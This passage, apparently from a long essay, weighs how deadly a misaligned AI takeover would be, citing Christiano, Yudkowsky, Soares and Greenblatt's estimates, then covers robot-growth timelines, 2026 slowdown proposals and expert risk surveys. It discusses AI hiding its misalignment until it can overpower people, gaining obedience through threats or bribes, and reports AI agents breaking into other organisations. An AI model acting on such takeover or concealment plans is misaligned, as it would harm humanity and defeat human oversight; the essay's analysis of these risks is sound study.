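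Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict between AIs. If several AIs were racing for territory, each might fear that a delay of a few days would let a rival take most of it. They might then wreck the Earth even if they would all have preferred to spare it.

### Why it might spare them

The main reason to hope people would survive is that sparing them would take very little of a powerful AI's time or resources. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting obscure species and honouring gods they don't believe in, so an AI with even a slight concern for people might give up that share of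 its resources to keep them alive.

Yudkowsky replied to a cruder version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose about one part in two billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason for him to do it. An AI that is completely indifferent to people would likewise have no reason to give up even this small amount of energy, because it would get nothing in return.

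This refutes the claim that people would be safe just because space is big. But Christiano's argument is about an AI that cares slightly about people, so it depends on whether a misaligned AI would care about them at all. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more powerful, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks the goals of real minds are messy, and knows of no intelligent system that could be relied on not to care at all.

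Christiano's view seems more plausible for systems trained on human writing and then trained to help people, because human survival is hardly a random goal for them. But a slight concern for people could take an unwelcome form. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something similar to people, and expects such an AI to replace people with a version it liked better. In the ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the AI breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything it does.

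Trade might also protect people, but only until an AI could use the same land and sunlight more productively. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If they specialise and trade, they need 25 and 45. But the law assumes that both sides go on existing, and it doesn't show that workers produce enough to pay for their food and land. Horses lost their jobs to cars even though horses could still pull carts.

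Bargaining is more promising before a takeover is complete. An AI unsure of winning might accept a deal that gave it some resources in return for leaving people alone, and it might keep human allies while it still had enemies. People would need a way to hold it to the deal after it became stronger.

More strangely, the AI might keep people alive, or store copies of their brains, in case it later met an alien civilisation that would pay for them. Soares accepts that this is plausible but calls such arguments "galaxy-brained". They are also very hard to test, and they give little reason to feel safer.

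The AI might need human workers. People run its power stations, repair its cables and make its chips, so an AI that killed them too early would soon stop running. This is the strongest of the reasons, but it applies only until machines can do the same work.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on many of these reasons in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50% of the people then alive will die on average, and there is about a 25% chance of human extinction.

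"Takeover" here means that misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, excluding power gained through deals with people that the AI largely honours. "Death" includes changing people against their will into someone very different, and replacing them with computer copies unless they would accept this on reflection. "Extinction" means that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
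|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts and killing to hold on to power | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| AI with a goal that involves killing people or drastically changing them | 8% | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Together, the causes give roughly a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51. This average combines cases where everyone dies with others where hardly anyone does, so it doesn't mean that half the population is likely to die.

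Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on a guess that there is an 85% chance the AI will have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that a slight reason won't be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a low priority. This leaves a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance that people survive the expansion, which Greenblatt raises to about 75% because the AI might care more strongly or might not want to expand quickly.

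A commenter on the essay found the reasoning sensible but couldn't put the chance of slight concern above 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85% would lower the chance of survival from 68% to about 10%. So people can accept the same argument and still disagree widely about whether a takeover would be deadly.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In an early reply to Soares, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI in power would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. Greenblatt later lowered the chance of killing more than 99% to about 20%. These estimates use a slightly different definition of death from the 2025 ones, so the differences between the two sets are not very informative.

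Even so, the estimates count against Jurkovic's view that AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. Even if takeover were certain, Greenblatt's figures would give only a 25% chance of extinction, which could take up to 300 years. Someone who expects near-certain death has to believe both that AI will take over and that it will care less about people than Greenblatt expects.

### Christiano's estimates

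In 2023 Christiano gave separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and a badly damaged future, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out:

- *AI takeover: 22%.* This includes a 15% chance that an AI built by people takes over, and a 7% chance that a smarter AI built by other AI does so later.
- *Most people die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.* This includes 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.
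- *Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.* This includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

"Powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most people" means more than half. Because the categories overlap, it helps to divide them up:

| Outcome | Probability |
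|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

By these estimates, a takeover is about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. Nearly half of the risk of mass death comes from causes other than takeover, and more than half of the damaged futures involve no mass death. The division is slightly rough because the ten-year limit applies to the deaths but not strictly to the takeovers. Christiano also warned that the numbers were loose guesses that could change from day to day.

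Christiano has become much more worried since then. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In a lecture that November, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The 22% from 2023, spread evenly over 20 years, would be only about 1% a year.

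*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two more figures from the lecture. Christiano compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can, and gave "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. The second figure includes people who are enslaved or whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage, so it is not an estimate of deaths alone.

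The newer numbers don't include a separate estimate of the chance of mass death after a takeover. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that in September Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and added that "most people could die". Christiano seems more confident about losing control than about what would follow. But *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano telling the audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, so the risk of death has also risen in Christiano's view.

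### How quickly could it happen?

An AI could take over long before it could keep running without people. It might need only the obedience of the people who run armies, banks and power stations. It could get that obedience through threats, bribes or good advice. To kill those people and still keep running, it would also need machines to mine metal, repair power lines and make replacement chips.

How long an AI would take to replace the people it relies on depends on how fast robots can build more robots. Suppose it has a million robots and needs 100 million. The robot population then has to double about 6.6 times. These robot counts are invented, but the growth rates come from comparisons in *AI 2027*.

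| Doubling time | Comparison | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | The world economy today | 133 years |
| 10 years | Slightly slower than the fastest-growing countries | 66 years |
| 1 year | A car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year | 6.6 years |
| 2 weeks | Some plants and insects | 3 months |

In *AI 2027*, robot factories working alone double about once a year, and faster while they can still trade with the human economy. Growth also starts faster because AI converts existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War, and directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

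A one-year doubling time is plausible for a mature robot industry run by superintelligence. But the comparison with a car factory leaves out the mines, steelworks and chip plants that supply it, which would also have to grow. Doubling every two weeks would require machines unlike any that people have built. Such machines are physically possible, since some insect populations grow that fast, but it is unclear how long it would take to invent them.

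The AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots. If it could keep a few data centres running on solar power and stored spare parts, a million robots might be enough to rebuild industry from there, and the wait would be much shorter. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient industry could be, partly because making advanced chips currently depends on suppliers all over the world.

This dependence protects people only from an AI that plans ahead. A system that was reckless, or that expected its developers to shut it down anyway, might kill millions of people and then fail when the power went off. Greenblatt pictures most of the deaths happening within a few years of a takeover, while full extinction could take much longer.

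### Would people see it coming?

Yudkowsky's argument implies that the most dangerous AI would give no warning. But humanity would get no warning at all only if every misaligned system hid its misalignment, including the weaker and more careless ones. If 20 such systems each had an independent 10% chance of revealing themselves before any of them could overpower humanity, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argued that a weaker AI may well try and fail to destroy humanity before any AI is strong enough to succeed.

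There have already been some warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, well before any AI was able to take over. In the November lecture, Christiano said people had now seen "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something very bad happened. The incidents are evidence against the idea that AI would behave perfectly until it tried to take over.

Even so, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's space probe example, correcting weaker systems may teach developers little about one that knows it could take over. Yudkowsky adds that if AI improves very quickly, several new problems could appear at once. People could therefore get many warnings about AI in general without getting any about the system that takes over.

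People also have to act on a warning for it to help. In *AI 2027*, the public reads about Agent-4 in a newspaper and the committee still votes to continue. The most visible warning might be the robots, since an AI could hardly hide the mines and factories needed to replace human workers. But people would probably be building all of this on purpose, to get richer or keep up with a rival country.

### Living under AI rule

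Surviving a takeover could mean very different things. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a slight concern for people might destroy the natural world and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the scans as computer programs. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but running people as programs might take only a trillionth, so an AI that cared very little might choose to do that instead.

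At the other extreme, life might seem better than it does now. In the last years of *AI 2027*, before the killing, leaders and managers still appear to be in charge. People could still raise children in that world, but it would not be an ordinary future because human institutions would no longer govern it.

An AI might also let every living person have a normal lifespan and then allow humanity to end. In the early reply to Soares, Greenblatt did not count this as killing people. Someone who was 40 when humans lost control could die peacefully at 85, having lost no years of life, but might never have grandchildren.

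The chance of dying in a takeover is therefore lower than the chance that a takeover ends ordinary life. If the risk of takeover were 20% and half of all people died in one, each person would have a 10% chance of being killed and a 20% chance of losing an ordinary future. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to save for old age, because a person who survived a takeover might still need housing and food, and could not count on the new rulers to provide them.

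## How ordinary life could continue

For life to stay ordinary, people would have to stay in charge, because nobody can make long-term plans, such as for retirement, that depend on the goodwill of AI rulers. People might stay in charge because nobody builds superintelligence for a long time. Alternatively, very capable AI might arrive, and people might keep control of it and still live lives they recognise.

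### If progress stalls

AI companies could run out of money to spend on bigger models. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. After about ten and a half years, one run would cost as much as the whole world economy produces in a year, so spending would have to level off long before then. The numbers are invented, but any growth that fast reaches the same limit within a decade or two. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could stop the growth sooner.

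AI progress would have to stall for about 40 years for a 25-year-old to reach retirement before it resumed. AI research went through slumps in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, when funders gave up on systems that had disappointed them, and each time the field recovered within about a decade. A slump now would leave behind data centres, trained models that anyone can copy, and proof that the methods work, so researchers could resume quickly once the money returned. The recent fall in pretraining loss suggests that no stall has begun. A natural stall of 40 years would probably require a barrier that nobody has found yet.

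### The proposals of 2026

People could also slow AI down on purpose. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers warn that automated research could push AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" progress. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By the evening of its release, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

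The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Soares thought this far too soft. The letter opens with the statement that a better future is "not guaranteed", while experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Soares wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Other critics saw any international agreement as a step towards tyranny. Mowshowitz responded to Soares's criticism by arguing that blunter wording would have reduced the number of signatures. That is probably true, but it means the signatures are weak evidence that these employees would support an actual slowdown.

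Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off holding back. The comparison fits companies that think they could win the race safely. They would be tempted to break an agreement even if their rivals kept it, so the agreement would need penalties. Reliable inspections might be enough for a company that expected a reckless race to kill its own staff too, because it would gladly hold back if it were sure everyone else was doing the same.

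On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of progress. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

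Anthropic has begun with a milder version. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones. It has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

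*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. Since Amodei's law targets frontier models, most small companies might escape those costs. But if the law exempted models that anyone can download, it would soon fail to cover systems as strong as today's leading models. If it covered downloadable models, small companies would face the costs Sacks describes.

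After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Asking Congress for a law partly answers this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the harder problem that Anthropic wants to be near the front to pull its rivals towards safer practices, but its presence there also pushes them to go faster. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls to slow down with the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen could cite a voluntary accord signed at the White House but no new laws.

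OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's plan, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closer than Amodei's plan to protecting ordinary life directly, since people can more easily govern systems they can still roughly follow. But Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of having no limits. That seems about right if the companies decide when to raise them, but too harsh if an independent body does.

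Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing in general, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because people would lose its benefits. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would leave most existing products alone but would be harder to enforce, because the forbidden research would happen on a company's own computers and look much like permitted research.

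### How long a slowdown would have to last

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes researchers will have "an extra year or two" to improve alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to learn about alignment from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong.

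A 90-day wait would change little while companies take months to build each generation of models, but it would change a lot if AI could build its successor in a week. The table's figure of ten generations to superintelligence is a guess made only for the example.

| Time to build each generation | Ten generations with no wait | With a 90-day wait after each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 7.5 years |
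| 1 month | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 2.7 years |

The rule could therefore stop an intelligence explosion from finishing within a few weeks, which would be very valuable, but it couldn't stretch one out until a 25-year-old reaches retirement. Spreading ten generations of AI over 50 years would require five years for each one, and companies would try to make every generation a bigger step.

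A two-year delay could still protect ordinary life for decades if researchers used it to learn how to keep control of the AI that comes next. People would then have to live alongside very capable AI, so even with a short slowdown, we still need to ask what that life would be like. Keeping superintelligence away for a whole working life would require a different kind of policy.

A treaty limiting AI training would have to cover every country able to build advanced AI. It would also have to keep up with better methods and data. Together, these made training about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, if the gains that Patel and Han measured on small models can be multiplied. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 180 in ten years. A treaty that only counted large clusters of chips would stop working, so governments would have to keep tightening the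 limit or restrict research, including what scientists could publish.

The agreement would also have to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an 8% chance of surviving for 50 years. The yearly risk would have to stay below 1.4% for it to have an even chance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so governments can keep an agreement going that long. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all built bombs in that time, and a single superintelligence built in secret might be enough to make an AI treaty fail. A delay of a few years looks achievable if the large companies and the American and Chinese governments want it, but 50 years would need stricter and more lasting cooperation than countries have managed with nuclear weapons.

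### Altman's lakes and Amodei's cures

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) describes a future in which superintelligence arrives and much of ordinary life continues. Altman thought the takeoff had already started, but expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families, be creative, play games and swim in lakes. He also expected intelligence and energy to become hugely abundant and whole classes of jobs to disappear. He thought people would find new things to do, as they have before, and wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs.

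Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) gives more detail about medicine. Amodei imagines AI fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and suggests that people might live to about 150. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described that essay as the dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed". The 2024 essay shows what success might look like, but gives no reason to think it is likely.

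Both essays depend on assumptions about who controls AI, where people get their money and how politics works:

| | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Researchers solve alignment before superintelligence spreads widely | Developers and governments deal with the main dangers |
| Income | New jobs appear, and greater wealth pays for new social policies | People keep some paid work at first, then society needs a new economic system, perhaps including a basic income |
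| Politics | Superintelligence is cheap, and no person, company or country has too much of it | Democracies keep the lead and share the benefits with countries that join them |

The essays' claims about what people enjoy are their most believable. People can swim in a lake without having a job or being the only intelligent beings, and they went on loving their families through the Industrial Revolution. But they need enough money to live near a lake, and the lake must not have been drained to cool a data centre. They also need some way to stop those things from being taken away, which the essays discuss much less.

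### What these pictures leave unchanged

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects in "Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens" that economists tend to change the technology in their models while keeping property, law and human demand fixed. The same objection applies to much optimistic writing about AI.

A retired teacher might live on shares in an AI company. The shares are worth something because a court would make the company pay its dividends. If AI runs the company, advises the judge, drafts the law and operates the police drones, the teacher's claim depends on systems that gain nothing by honouring it. The company might also need human customers less, because AI systems that controlled money could buy chips and electricity from one another. This would contradict economists' usual assumption that production ends up serving human buyers.

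Optimists can answer that property has survived enormous changes before. Some English families own land that their ancestors held long before the steam engine. But property has survived best when the people with power also owned some. After the Russian Revolution, the new government refused to pay the old one's debts, and foreigners who had thought tsarist bonds were a safe investment lost nearly everything. A transfer of power to AI would be a larger break than the revolution was.

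The objection weakens Altman's position more than Amodei's, because Amodei accepts that the present economic system will eventually stop making sense. He mentions an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward and give people resources accordingly. People might live comfortably in that economy, but they would depend on the AI systems for those resources.

### Rich, retired and outnumbered

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) explores what could happen if property rights survived. Software copies of human minds run the economy it describes and make it double in size roughly every month. Someone with $10,000 invested in a fund that grew with the economy would have about $41 million a year later. People who owned nothing when the change began couldn't earn a living, because a copy would do any job for less than a person needs to buy food. They would need charity, insurance or a government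 willing to tax the copies.

Even a traditional pension might not be enough. If land kept its share of this economy, rents would also grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and a pension that rose with the price of bread would not cover the rent on a flat. Hanson expects the copies to crowd into a few dense cities, which would leave cheaper land elsewhere, so retired people might have to move.

The copies leave human savings alone partly because they rely on the same laws to deal with each other, and seizing one group's savings would make every other group nervous. Hanson points out that rich countries today don't kill their pensioners and take their money, although they could. This argument is reasonable for copies of human minds, which would have human habits and perhaps human relatives, but it is much weaker for AI that can settle its own disputes without human courts. Hanson also thinks the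 whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, so savings that survived it might face several more upheavals before their owners turned 70.

### Living traditionally by choice

Some people might keep their old way of life inside the transformed world. About 400,000 Amish people in North America already do something similar, living mostly without cars or mains electricity, close to people who have both. Most of their children choose to stay when they grow up. People also still enjoy chess nearly 30 years after a computer beat the world champion, so an activity can remain enjoyable even when machines are better at it.

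People can enjoy chess without anyone needing them to play, but a nurse may love the work because patients would suffer without it. A village that employed human nurses as a tradition could not restore that reason if AI did the job far better at a hospital next door. Parents would also face a hard choice if that hospital could save their sick child. The Amish themselves use modern hospitals.

Traditional communities also depend on outsiders' permission. In 1965 Congress let the Amish opt out of Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish sell furniture and food to their neighbours, and the US armed forces defend them. In a more extreme case, the people of North Sentinel Island live as they like because India forbids anyone to visit, and they have no say in whether the ban continues. If AI gave humanity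 the same kind of protection, people might live very traditional lives, but not under human institutions.

Competition could undermine the choice even without a threat from outside. Suppose the parents in a town agree not to use AI tutors or drugs that improve memory. A few families cheat, and their children win the few jobs and university places that remain. The other parents then have to do the same or accept that their children will lose out. The Amish limit this pressure by needing few outside jobs and excluding members who break the rules. That would be much harder in a country of 60 million people, especially if it had to defend itself against neighbours that made full use of AI.

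So living traditionally is a realistic option for some people, as long as a friendly government protects them. Most people would have this option only if they controlled that government.

### Pensions, school, children and old age

A pension entitles today's workers to a share of what the economy produces later. Many state pensions rely on taxes on wages. If wages make up half of national income, a 20% tax on them raises 10% of that income. If AI cut wages to a tenth of income while the economy grew fivefold, the tax would raise the same sum as before, but far more people would need the money because they had lost their jobs. Governments would have to tax the owners of AI instead, or own part of the companies. The economy would produce enough to support these people, so the problem would be political.

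School would lose much of its purpose if no employer needed what it taught. It could still be worth attending for friendship and the pleasure of learning, as music lessons are for children who will never play professionally. More importantly, a society that wanted to stay in charge would need school to teach voters, judges and officials enough to notice when an AI's advice was bad. Governments would have to pay for years of difficult education that earned its students nothing, and young people would have to see some point in it.

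Parenthood looks more likely to last, because people want children for reasons that have little to do with the economy. Parents need a home, an income and time, and AI might give them more of all three. They would also have to remain the main influence on their children, even when AI companions were more patient and always available. The law could help by letting parents decide how much their children used such companions. It would be harder to ensure that children had adult roles to grow into. Those roles need not be paid, but a child whom nobody will ever rely on has a very different future from one who may become a nurse, a mayor or a parent.

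Success against ageing would disturb ordinary life the most. Someone who works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85 needs to save about a third of their income to spend the same amount each year in retirement, ignoring interest and taxes. If they lived to 150 and still retired at 65, they would need to save 68%. To save only a third, they would have to work until about 108. People would also need to rethink marriage vows, inheritance and prison sentences. Medicine that kept people healthy until 95 would leave the usual life course in place, but the medicine Amodei describes would greatly lengthen it, and an end to ageing would abolish it. People could refuse treatment, although few would want to age and die while their friends stayed young. Hardly anyone would call this a catastrophe, and some people who now expect an ordinary life would happily give it up.

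Governments would have to guarantee most of these things, since families and charities can't tax AI companies or enforce a law on child-rearing. A pension promised in 2030 must still be paid in 2070, perhaps by a government that no longer needs its citizens' work. People are in a better position to demand such guarantees while employers still need staff and armies need soldiers. Constitutional rights and public ownership of shares in AI companies would make the promises harder to break. But both depend on court orders being enforced, so people would first have to make sure that the police and the army still answered to the public.

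## What experts, forecasters and markets expect

How much anyone should rely on such promises depends on how likely each kind of future is. Many people have estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and their estimates range from about 0.1% this century to more than 50% within three years. The interest rates investors accept on long-term loans are also some evidence of what they expect.

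### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known survey of AI researchers is already dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what 2,778 researchers thought in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. All had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of the last.

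| Year of survey | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 (a different team) | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% |

In 2023, 68% of the researchers thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 9%, higher than the median because a minority gave much higher estimates.

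The middle outcomes in these surveys matter more for an ordinary future than the extremes, which are usually the ones quoted. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave a 27% probability to an "on balance good" outcome, 16% to a neutral one and 10% to an "on balance bad" one. Medians don't add up exactly, but the typical researcher seems to have put at least half of the probability on outcomes that were not extreme. Some of those outcomes could still be very strange, since the survey had no question about daily life.

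Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction, using different wording for different groups. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of the group said at least 10%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely, yet 51% of that group said at least 10%.

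The wording affected the dates far more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but the difference between 5% and 10% is not reliable.

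Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Before the talk, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers.

AI Impacts, the group behind the series, ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, the group's *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

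### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. In the summer of 2024, the team instead used an open question, asking researchers what one thing about AI worried them most.

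Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Alignment and control were named by 4%. Of the 4,260 researchers in the full sample, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, but the survey answers don't fully support that conclusion. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are therefore compatible. The typical researcher in 2023 and 2024 thought disaster was possible but unlikely, and had other concerns.

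### The forecasting panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has much newer figures from the surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In June 2025, the institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons.

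The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The scenarios were much like those Karger and colleagues gave to economists.

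| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even in the rapid world, the median expert sees a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century. Jurkovic is far more pessimistic and thinks AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years, but a 10% risk is still very high by any normal standard. The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics, at 15%, so they attribute most of the danger to AI.

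The question does not cover a takeover that killed nobody or gradual disempowerment, though either could end ordinary life. Panelists did answer one question about human institutions. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

Experts and superforecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as blocking a release, because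 Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that the panelists were right to take government action seriously.

The panel answered before Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, so its next estimates may be higher.

### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also published in June, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

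Together these give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The panel's typical expert therefore expects AGI by about the time someone who is 25 now would retire, though far later than the AI Futures Project does.

There are good reasons to think these dates are too late. In the same survey, experts predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in 2026.

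The panel's views have moved slowly in the direction of these surprises. In 2025, 38% of the experts who answered both times thought AI would most likely have the impact of a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040. Nine months later, 53% did. On average, experts now give a 35% chance to an impact of that size, which would leave ordinary life largely intact if electricity is a guide. They give 24% to an impact like that of agriculture, which changed nearly everything about how people lived, and 11% to one like the rise of humans.

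### The dispute over 23%

The catastrophe forecasts differ so much between slow and rapid progress that we need to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel's most quoted number is from 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. Readers then noticed that nobody had asked the experts for that probability.

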